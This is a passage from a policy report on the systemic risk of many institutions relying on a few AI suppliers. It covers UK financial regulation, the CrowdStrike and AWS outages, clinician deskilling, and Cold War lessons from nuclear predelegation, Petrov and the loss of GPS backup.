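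| Starlink outage, July 2025 | None | About 2.5 hours | Missions without live video |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Press reports seven weeks earlier | No restoration announced | Reportedly another cloud |
| Claude Fable 5 | Not established | About 18 days | Not established |
| OpenAI's pause of tool use | Not established | No fixed end | For the Pentagon, Gemini or Grok |

A copy of the model on the institution's own network would help in most of these situations. But it would keep running if the maker discovered a dangerous flaw and halted the model everywhere else. The institution would then need someone who hears about the flaw promptly, understands it, and has the authority to switch off a system that people rely on.

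## Shared dependence in banks, hospitals and public services

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude. But if a model that many banks use suddenly stopped working, they would all need a replacement at once, and the remaining suppliers might not have enough capacity to serve them.

### How sensible choices create a shared weakness

Suppose five banks are choosing an AI supplier. The best supplier's service works 99.9 per cent of the time, and its rivals' services work 99.5 per cent. Choosing the best one cuts a bank's expected downtime from about 44 hours a year to about 9, so all five choose it, and their customers gain on average. But all five banks now lose the service at the same time, for about nine hours a year. If they used five suppliers that failed independently, they would almost never all lose service at once. A customer who can't pay from one bank can often pay from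 another, but the banks' individually reasonable choices have removed that option during an outage.

Banks may not know that they rely on the same base model. One might buy fraud detection from a software firm, another a document reader from a consultancy and a third a chatbot from a start-up, all running on that model. Each bank knows its vendor and each vendor knows its supplier, but nobody has a full list of the banks that depend on the model. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, writes that individual firms cannot see such a dependency from their own position or reduce it through their own controls. A single bank can also overlook its dependence on a model when no one use matters much, even though many services would lose it at once.

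The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a survey with the Bank of England in October 2026. The three largest cloud providers accounted for 79 per cent of the cloud relationships that firms reported, and the three largest model suppliers for 54 per cent of the model relationships, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). CMS's *BoE/FCA* gives the 2024 figures as 73 and 44 per cent. The trend is uncertain because the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. The percentages also count every relationship equally, whether a bank uses a model to check for fraud or to draft emails.

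*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important, up from 35 per cent in 2024. Only 24 per cent of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI they bought, compared with 77 per cent for the AI they built.

### What the financial authorities have found

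The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. In April 2025 it named operational risks from AI suppliers as one of four areas to watch. The others were AI in banks' core decisions, AI in financial markets and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, had already listed reliance on a few suppliers among the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this, partly because they lacked data.

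In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a "wait and see" approach to AI. It called for AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct supervision by the end of the year. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), she wrote that firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risks could grow rapidly. By late November the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI as deepening the links between financial institutions "through common technologies and providers".

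These bodies largely agree on how one supplier's failure could spread, but none appears to have published an estimate of the damage. The 2026 survey gives a reason to think the damage would be limited for now. Although 80 per cent of firms had deployed AI agents, most of the agents only recommended actions, and just 2 per cent of firms had given any agent broad autonomy. Staff who lose a system that makes recommendations can still make the decisions themselves, if they have the time and know how.

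That may not last, since firms are under pressure to adopt AI quickly. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls for "rapidly scaled AI across the entire sector". A bank that held back to protect the system would bear the cost alone, while others would get most of the benefit.

### When half the supply disappears

If three suppliers carry 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a sector's AI work and the largest fails, the other two must double their output to cover its share, from 30 to 60 per cent of the sector's work and from 20 to 40 per cent. In general, when a supplier with share *s* fails, the others must increase their output by *s*/(1 − *s*). That is 25 per cent if the smallest supplier fails and about 43 per cent if the middle one does.

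The two remaining suppliers together do half the sector's work, so they can take over the failed supplier's half only if they normally leave half their capacity idle. If they normally run at 80 per cent of capacity, they can do at most 62.5 per cent of the sector's work (50 ÷ 0.8), which leaves room for only a quarter of the failed supplier's work.

AI suppliers can't quickly add computing capacity. Large models run on specialised chips that are expensive to leave idle, and a new data centre needs land, power and often more than a year of construction. A contract with a second supplier therefore lets a bank send requests but doesn't necessarily guarantee that the supplier will answer them all. Suppliers commonly limit how many requests a customer can send.

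A bank can pay for reserved capacity, but it needs to know whether anyone else has reserved the same machines. A supplier might sell one reserve to ten banks on the assumption that only one will need it at a time. That is reasonable if the banks' problems are unrelated, but if all ten share a main supplier and it fails, they will all claim the reserve at once. Rehearsals wouldn't expose this, because a bank that practises switching to the reserve is probably the only one doing so at the time.

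On 4 June 2024 ChatGPT went down, and Claude and the AI search service Perplexity had trouble the same day. TechCrunch speculated that users leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two.

The sector wouldn't have to replace all of the lost work, however. Firms in the 2026 survey rated only about 7 per cent of their AI systems as highly important. If those systems made up 7 per cent of the computing load, the failed supplier's essential work would come to 3.5 per cent of the sector's total, and the remaining suppliers have room for 12.5 per cent. The true share could be much higher, because some systems use far more computing than others. But the estimate suggests that an agreed order of priority could do more good, and more cheaply, than a large idle reserve.

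Someone would have to decide that order before an outage. A supplier can't tell a payment check from a marketing email unless its customers label them, and every customer has a reason to call its own work essential. Regulators could start with a few firms, since ten of the respondents ran 62 per cent of the highly important systems.

### CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, which watches for attacks. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to delete a file by hand. By 25 July about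 97 per cent of the Windows machines with Falcon were back online.

Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble. In England the outage disrupted EMIS, the records system used in more than half of general practices, and some doctors went back to paper. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who had been scanning hospital networks for other reasons, detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. More than 200 of the affected hospital services dealt directly with patient care, such as access to health records and the monitoring of unborn babies. About 58 per cent of the affected services came back within six hours. CrowdStrike disputed the findings because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. The study didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

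The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, began late on 19 October 2025 in northern Virginia. Two copies of an automated program were updating the internet addresses of a widely used database service. One was slow and put an old set of addresses into use just after the other had installed a newer set. The faster copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left the database with no address. Engineers had to repair this by hand, which took under three hours. By then other AWS services that relied on the database had a backlog of failed work, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

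Downdetector, which collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million reports. In Britain, customers of Lloyds and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts, and the outage also affected the tax authority's website. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites it as evidence of how much British finance depends on a few providers. A British bank might not have expected a fault in Virginia to affect its customers, especially if it had bought the affected service from another firm.

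In both cases, recovery took many times longer than correcting the original mistake. An institution whose backup arrangements last only as long as a supplier needs to fix a fault will therefore exhaust them before its systems recover. Buying computers from several manufacturers would not have protected a hospital if all the computers ran CrowdStrike's software.

An ordinary programming mistake caused the first outage and badly coordinated automation caused the second, so neither is evidence about AI judgement. Both were also obvious. A nurse who sees a blue error screen knows to switch to paper, but a model can keep giving prompt, well-written answers after it has become less accurate. Shelby calls this "silent degradation" and gives the example of a credit model whose decisions get worse as a bank takes on a new kind of customer. If such a model scored 2,000 applications a day and its error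 rate rose from 3 to 6 per cent, it would make 1,800 extra wrong decisions in 30 days while the bank's monitoring showed no downtime.

Shelby therefore wants firms to set limits for accuracy as well as lost time, and to keep testing their models on cases with known answers. This is harder with a bought model, because the supplier may change it without notice. Lewis Silkin reports that in the survey, checks before deployment were much more common than monitoring afterwards.

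If all lenders used the same credit model, an applicant it misjudged could be refused everywhere. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a similar pattern in older commercial image, speech and text services, all of which failed some of the same people.

There appears to be no public record of a 2026 AI service outage affecting a hospital, a bank's payments or emergency calls. The nearest case is the order that made American agencies drop Claude, but the agencies do not appear to have published what stopped working. Perhaps few essential services yet depend on a language model from minute to minute, or institutions may have had problems and kept them private. The FCA now wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Those reports should make it easier to tell which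 explanation is right.

### Can people take over?

Many institutions count on their staff to take over if an AI system fails. Shelby calls this fallback "fictional" if the institution has cut the staff who would do the work or let their skills decline. He sorts AI uses into three classes:

- *Substitutable*: another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- *Degradable*: the service could continue in a reduced form, with people or simpler software.
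- *Irreducible*: the service stops without the model.

A service can change from degradable to irreducible without anyone deciding it should. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 customer calls a day and employs 200 people, who can each answer 50. An AI assistant then takes over 70 per cent of the calls, and the bank cuts its staff to 60. If the assistant fails, 7,000 callers a day will get no answer, even though the bank still plans for people to take over. Like this example, Shelby's are invented, and he has not tested his classification on real firms. A bank can test the classification on its own service by switching the assistant off for a day.

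Staff who keep their jobs may still lose some of their skill. In a paper published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then did some examinations with it and some without.

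| Examinations | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| Without AI, in the three months afterwards | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| With AI, in the three months afterwards | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

When doctors worked without AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower after their centres introduced it than before, equivalent to detections in 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance could plausibly account for much of this difference.

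The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the decline. The researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so they may have been tired or hurried. Some critics doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose much skill in three months. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, perhaps because they had become less attentive in every examination, or because the patients or the workload had changed.

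A randomised trial could separate these explanations. Researchers would give AI to a random half of a group of doctors for a year, then have all of them examine the same recorded colonoscopies without it. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Doctors who had used it for every examination for two years might do worse in an outage, or they might concentrate harder because they knew it was off.

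Regular practice without AI is the obvious precaution, but doctors could miss more adenomas during it. If AI raises detection by about 3 percentage points, as the gap between 22.4 and 25.3 per cent suggests, a hospital that did one examination in ten without it would miss adenomas in about 3 more patients per 1,000. Practising on recordings would avoid this, though it takes up doctors' time and may not preserve all the skills a live examination needs.

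### Rules for the suppliers

Financial regulators in the EU and Britain can now supervise suppliers as well as banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Britain's rules for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, took effect the same month, but they bind a supplier only after the Treasury has designated it. Separate British rules set the banks' own duties.

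| | EU (DORA) | UK (critical third parties) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has duties | About 20 kinds of financial firm, and designated technology suppliers | Designated suppliers of technology or other services |
| What firms must do | Manage technology risks, report major incidents, test systems, keep a register of contracts and plan exits from critical suppliers | Separate rules require them to set a limit on disruption to each important service and show they can stay within it |
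| What designated suppliers must do | Provide information, admit inspectors and respond to recommendations | Follow binding rules, test scenarios, assess themselves and report incidents to regulators and customers |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |

The first four British designations, in July 2026, covered cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British or the EU list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and also give banks access to other companies' models through their clouds. But British oversight covers only the services that regulators consider systemic, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with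 new safeguards for major technology providers*. The Treasury's announcement named the companies but not the services covered, so it is unclear whether those services include any AI model.

Breeden wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI supplier if the failure of its services would threaten financial stability. Since most AI agents in British finance only make recommendations, the authorities could reasonably argue that no AI developer meets that test yet. But designation is slow. Parliament passed the law in 2023, and the first designations took effect three years later. Foundation models accounted for 17 per cent of uses in 2024, and generative AI, a similar category, accounted for 56 per cent of the systems in the 2026 survey. If the Treasury waits until banks can't do without a model, they may depend on it for years before anyone supervises its maker. The Treasury Committee welcomed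 the July designations but said the government might need to add specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

Designation could also increase concentration if banks took it as an endorsement. Supervision may make a supplier less likely to fail, but it doesn't create spare capacity at its rivals. Form3, which processes payments, runs on several clouds so that payments continue if one of them fails. Its designation suggests that so many institutions now rely on it for this protection that Form3 has itself become a point of shared dependence.

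The registers of contracts may be more useful for finding hidden dependencies. Under DORA, each firm has to list its technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and regulators can combine the lists to find suppliers that firms didn't know they shared. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Regulators will be able to identify a shared base model from the registers only if the software firms in between disclose which one they use.

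Identifying a shared supplier doesn't make it easier to replace. Many firms in the 2026 survey described their cloud providers as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

Neither DORA nor the British regime covers hospitals or government departments. The EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires many hospitals to manage the risks from their own suppliers, but no European authority supervises technology suppliers for hospitals the way financial regulators now do for banks. Half of Europe's hospitals could therefore rely on a model that no authority supervises in this way, unless enough banks also used it.

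## Earlier reliance on a few decisive weapons and systems

Governments relied on a few decisive systems long before AI. The best-documented case is the New Look, President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy from 1953 to 1961, under which the United States cut its ground forces and relied more on nuclear weapons and the bombers that carried them. Its supporters defended it on cost, much as people now defend relying on a few frontier models. Declassified records show how the policy affected the president's choices in a crisis and his control over the weapons.

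### A bigger bang for the buck

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States was fighting in Korea and heading for a budget deficit of $9.4 billion. In October he approved NSC 162/2, a secret policy paper by the National Security Council (1953), which advises the president on defence and foreign affairs. The council expected the Soviet threat to last many years. It reasoned that large deficits would bring inflation or very high taxes, either of which would weaken the economy that paid for the armed forces. It therefore wanted to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost". Nuclear weapons would be the basis of American strength, and in a war the United States would consider them "as available for use as other munitions". Allies would supply most of the troops for local conflicts.

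Secretary of State John Foster Dulles (1954), in *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, explained the saving to the public. As long as an enemy could choose where and how to fight, he said, the United States had to prepare for war in the Arctic and the tropics, on land, at sea and in the air. Security already cost more than $50 billion a year. If the country instead threatened to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing", it could pick the forces that gave the most deterrence for the money. Dulles compared this to a town where people lock their doors and rely on a shared security system instead of paying for an armed guard in every home. Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, usually gets credit for the phrase "a bigger bang for the buck", which summed up the same idea.

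The figures come from Watson's (1998) official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954*. Spending figures are for fiscal years 1953 and 1956, and the other rows compare December 1952 with June 1956.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence spending | $43.9 billion | $35.8 billion | −18 per cent |
| Army spending | $16.6 billion | $8.7 billion | −48 per cent |
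| Air Force spending | $15.2 billion | $16.7 billion | +10 per cent |
| Military personnel | 3.56 million | 2.81 million | −21 per cent |
| Army personnel | 1.53 million | 1.03 million | −33 per cent |
| Air Force combat wings | 83 | 118 | +42 per cent |

The fighting in Korea stopped in July 1953, so some of these cuts would probably have happened under any president. The shift of money from the Army to the Air Force is better evidence of the new policy.

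Part of the saving came from cutting or postponing forces that could have served as a fallback. The plan called for a mobile reserve in the United States to deal with threats that local forces couldn't handle. The administration postponed it to save money, and by the end of 1954 it did not exist. The Air Force planned for 11 wings of troop transports instead of 17, and the Navy was giving up a third of its capacity to land troops from the sea. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, thought the country's commitments required at least 28 divisions, but the Army had 18 by mid-1956. Eisenhower warned Congress in January 1955 against "undue reliance on one weapon", but his budgets continued to favour nuclear bombers and air defence.

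### Fewer choices in a small crisis

When the council adopted the policy in NSC 162/2, it noted that the threat of general war would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression" once both sides could devastate each other. William Kaufmann, a political scientist at Princeton, developed this objection in *The Requirements of Deterrence* (1954). A threat works only if the enemy believes it, and an enemy might well doubt that the United States would start a nuclear war over a small or distant territory. The enemy could then make a series of modest gains, and each time the president would have to choose between a catastrophic war and backing down.

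Dulles soon qualified his speech. TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity* quotes him as saying that the essential thing was the capacity to retaliate instantly, and that he had never said the United States would always do so. According to *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), republished by Teaching American History, Eisenhower said the doctrine wasn't new, while Dulles still said it was.

In May 1954, less than four months after the speech, the communist-led Viet Minh defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. The United States had paid for much of the French war effort but did not intervene. Watson describes strategic air power as effectively useless in that kind of conflict.

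Four years later China shelled islands held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. Eisenhower overruled some of his commanders and ordered them not to use nuclear weapons against China if it blockaded the Taiwan Strait, according to declassified Air Force documents described in The New York Sun's *Eisenhower Opposed Using Nuclear Weapons*. American warships escorted supply convoys towards the islands instead. Eisenhower had this option partly because the Navy had kept its warships through the earlier cuts. It had 401 at the end of 1952 and 404 in mid-1956.

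General Maxwell Taylor, who succeeded Ridgway in 1955, spent four years arguing for stronger ground forces. In *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960), he wrote that massive retaliation left the country's leaders only two choices, general nuclear war or compromise and retreat. He proposed a strategy of "flexible response", with enough different kinds of forces to answer an attack at any level.

### Authority given in advance

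Reliance on nuclear weapons also made it harder for the president to keep control of them. In the age of bombers, he would have had at least three or four hours to decide whether to use them, but missiles cut this to about 15 minutes, according to a declassified account from the National Security Archive. A surprise attack might also kill him or cut off his communications. Eisenhower therefore gave subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, a practice called *predelegation*.

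In 1956 President Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons for air defence over American territory. The same year, the National Security Council's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy* allowed him to authorise other uses "in advance". He approved the broad principles for this in May 1957, and officials spent more than two years turning them into instructions. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions to late 1959.

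William Burr (2001) of the archive, who published the instructions, names the heads of the Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the commanders given the authority. They could use nuclear weapons if the United States or a major American force was under heavy attack and there was no time or means to consult the president. Their authority lasted only until they could reach him or his successor. For forces overseas, the instructions mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

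Eisenhower tried to limit the danger. He reviewed the drafts himself, objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* ordered the commander to try all available means of communication before acting. But once he had established that communication was impossible, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. A severe enough communications failure could therefore have counted as evidence of war. Much of the memorandum is still secret, and the missing text may contain further safeguards.

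The argument for predelegation was that without it, one bomb on Washington might have left the armed forces with nobody to give orders. An enemy who expected this would have had good reason to strike there first. Predelegation made the command system more resilient by weakening the president's control over it. But its secrecy reduced its value as a deterrent, since the Soviet Union could only guess that it existed.

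Presidents Kennedy and Johnson appear to have continued the instructions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In 1968 Johnson changed them to rule out a nuclear reply to a purely conventional attack. No commander ever used the authority, but this is weak evidence that it was safe, because the United States never suffered the kind of attack that would have tested it.

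### Deterrence at an affordable price

The New Look's defenders can point to good results. Under Eisenhower, the Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe, the United States fought no other war on the scale of Korea, and defence spending fell from about 14 per cent of the economy in 1953 to about 9 per cent in 1960. The government ran a budget surplus in three of those years. *The "New Look"* (2003), a sympathetic account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says Eisenhower invested in air power largely because it cost less than keeping the very large army and navy that had fought in Korea.

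A nuclear threat can also work even if the enemy thinks it is probably a bluff. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit if the United States did nothing and lose 99 if it retaliated. The attacker would lose on average if the chance of retaliation exceeded 1 per cent. But Kaufmann's objection still applies to smaller gains, because the enemy may think the chance of a nuclear war over a minor island is practically zero.

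It's hard to tell how much the New Look contributed to peace in Europe. The council judged in 1953 that the Soviet Union was unlikely to start a general war before mid-1955. It cited America's ability to retaliate, but also the change of leadership after Stalin's death, unrest in Eastern Europe and Moscow's uncertain prospects of victory. The nuclear stockpile also grew. It reached 720 bombs in President Truman's last year in office, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), and held more than 18,000 weapons by 1960.

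President Kennedy adopted flexible response in 1961 and brought Taylor back from retirement to advise him. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs worried that American credibility was eroding and that this encouraged communist leaders to take more risks (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2011). In the year to June 1962 the Army grew from about 859,000 soldiers to almost 1.07 million, partly because of a crisis over Berlin. The larger army gave Kennedy and Johnson more choices, but also made it easier to send troops to Vietnam. A shortage of suitable forces may have helped keep Eisenhower out of Indochina in 1954.

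### Making nuclear forces safer

A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders its use and never go off otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma", because a measure that helps with one aim often hurts the other. A lock that needs a code can stop a thief from firing a weapon, but it can also stop a soldier who has a valid order but not the code.

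The *two-person rule*, which requires two authorised people to act together, makes an unauthorised launch less likely but also makes it less likely that a valid order is carried out. Suppose each missile officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of trying to launch without orders, and a 1 per cent chance of failing to turn the key when properly ordered. If two officers act independently, the chance that both try an unauthorised launch in the same year is 1 in 100 million, and the chance that both obey a valid order is about 98 per cent, down from 99 per cent for one officer.

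The Air Force recovered the lost reliability by adding crews. In the Minuteman missile force, five underground control centres share each group of 50 missiles, and a launch normally requires commands from two of them. With crews like those in the example, the chance that fewer than two would carry out a valid order is less than one in a million. An unauthorised launch would still normally need four people in two places. This arrangement works only if the crews fail independently, but a convincing forged order would deceive all of them.

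*Permissive action links* are coded locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right numbers. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. In June 1962, Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a collection of sources on nuclear command, lists 1963 papers about giving the locks top priority and using them with Minuteman missiles.

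Some commanders disliked anything that might delay a launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set its missiles' launch codes to eight zeros, so the lock had no effect. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, the lock was a formality, like an officer's approval of a list that nobody has time to read.

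These measures prevent unauthorised launches, but they don't let anyone stop a president who gives a valid order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

Having three nuclear delivery forces (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) reduced the pressure to decide quickly. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, had argued in the late 1950s that deterrence was precarious and that forces based close to the enemy faced especially demanding conditions. The first American submarine with long-range missiles went on patrol in November 1960. Because an attacker could not easily find it, the president no longer had to fire within minutes or risk losing the entire nuclear force. Rivalry between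 the Air Force and the Navy explains the three forces at least as much as careful design does, and all three still depend on shared warning and communications systems.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet missile-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very tense, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

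Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He had also worked on the satellite system and knew that it was new and unreliable. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov kept a false warning from going further at a dangerous moment. People often say he saved the world, but nobody can know whether someone else would have stopped the warning later. A retired Soviet general confirmed the false alarm in the 1990s, but most of the details come from Petrov's own interviews. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would all have had to act on the warning. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006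 that a single person could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because the decision required confirmation from several systems. Moscow has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is true that radar would not have confirmed the warning.

Petrov's case is better evidence of what makes a human check work. He had a second source of information, understood the machine's weaknesses, and was willing to contradict it with only minutes to decide. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to follow orders, and he thought they might have reported an attack. If he was right, the check depended on who was on duty that night.

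### The Grand Fleet at Jutland

In the First World War, Britain relied heavily on the Grand Fleet, whose battleships blockaded Germany and protected the shipping that brought in much of Britain's food. Winston Churchill later wrote that its commander, Admiral John Jellicoe, was the only man on either side who could have lost the war in an afternoon.

At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, the British commander, Admiral Jellicoe, had 28 modern battleships and the Germans had 16. When German torpedo boats attacked, he turned his battleships away, and the German fleet escaped. He had told the Admiralty in 1914 that he would not chase a retreating enemy into a possible trap of mines and submarines. Britain lost 14 ships and about 6,100 men, compared with Germany's 11 ships and about 2,550 men, but the British blockade of Germany continued.

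Churchill's remark probably overstates the danger at Jutland, where Britain lost none of its modern battleships. Even a disastrous defeat might have taken months to decide the war, and Britain's allies had navies too. But Jellicoe feared such a defeat because Britain had no substitute for its fleet, so he would not take the risks that might have destroyed the German fleet.

Three of Britain's battlecruisers, which were faster but more lightly armoured than its battleships, blew up, killing more than 3,300 men. Many historians blame the crews' habit of stacking explosive charges outside the magazines and leaving protective doors open so that they could fire faster. This was a common-cause failure because the separate ships shared the same dangerous practice.

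### GPS and the missing backup

The Global Positioning System (GPS), a network of about 30 satellites run by the US military, is more like AI than a battleship is, because people use it all day. Besides location, it provides precise time, which phone networks, power grids and banks rely on. RTI International, a research institute, estimated in 2019 that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day.

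A system can keep running while producing errors, as GPS did on a small scale in January 2016. As operators retired an old satellite, faulty data caused about half of the others to broadcast a time that was off by 13 millionths of a second. The signals still looked normal, but the error set off alarms in telecommunications equipment for hours.

A second satellite navigation system can protect against one operator's mistakes. When Europe's Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers also used GPS. But both systems send faint signals on similar frequencies, so one jammer can block both.

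A ground-based radio system with much stronger signals would fail for different reasons than GPS. The United States had such a system, Loran-C, but the government called it obsolete and shut it down in 2010, expecting to save $190 million over five years. By RTI's estimate, losing GPS for five hours would cost more than that. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for Loran-C, which would have needed an expensive upgrade and could not have replaced every use of GPS.

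In 2018 Congress ordered a ground-based backup for the GPS time signal within two years, subject to funding. The Transportation Department tested 11 technologies in 2020, but by 2025 the country still had no national backup. Britain ended most of its service on Loran, a ground-based radio navigation system, in 2015, and in 2023 it announced plans for a modern version. GPS is free to its users, so few of them will pay for a backup they hope never to need, and each agency can leave the cost to another. The US Naval Academy took a cheaper precaution in 2015 and resumed teaching future officers to navigate by the stars.

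### How far the comparison with AI holds

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use nuclear arms control as their main guide to military AI but accept that the analogy is imperfect. They note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons while private companies lead in AI, that AI is digital, and that it is advancing much faster than nuclear weapons did.

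Ownership affects which safeguards a government can impose. Kennedy could order locks for weapons that his government owned. To get a similar control over a commercial AI model, the Pentagon has to write it into a contract or build it into its own software around the model, and check it again with each new version. The control would also be harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI model will behave safely.

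Armed forces can surround nuclear weapons with slow procedures and lose little, because nobody has used one in war since 1945. A targeting team that needed two people and a code for every AI output would get almost nothing done, but it could reserve such steps for the few outputs that lead directly to an attack. Frequent use also lets an institution count a model's mistakes within weeks, while historians still can't measure how well nuclear deterrence worked.

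AI decision-support software is more like the Soviet warning satellites than the missiles, because AI, unlike a warhead, often shapes what the person deciding believes. Neither locks on the weapons nor a rule like the proposed ban on AI launch decisions would have corrected the false report that reached Petrov.

Predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons was attractive while an attack might destroy the president's means of responding before he could decide. Submarines that could survive an attack gave him more time. Similarly, a hospital that can work safely without its AI model for a day can switch it off and investigate a strange result. Being able to do without a system makes it easier to question, but this helps much less when an outside threat requires an immediate response, as with a missile heading for a ship.

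The New Look and the closure of Loran-C also show why institutions tend to cut too much. The savings appeared in the next budget, while the lost options mattered only in a crisis that might never come. A command that replaces its analysts with AI will likewise see its payroll fall at once, but it may not learn what else the analysts did until the model fails. The advantage it gains from AI may not last. Eisenhower's council expected America's nuclear lead to lose much of its value as the Soviet arsenal grew, and the best AI model usually keeps its lead for only a few weeks.

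Language models tend to share errors, so three of them may fail for the same reason, as the three British battlecruisers that blew up at Jutland probably did. A bomber, a missile silo and a submarine are less likely to share a weakness.
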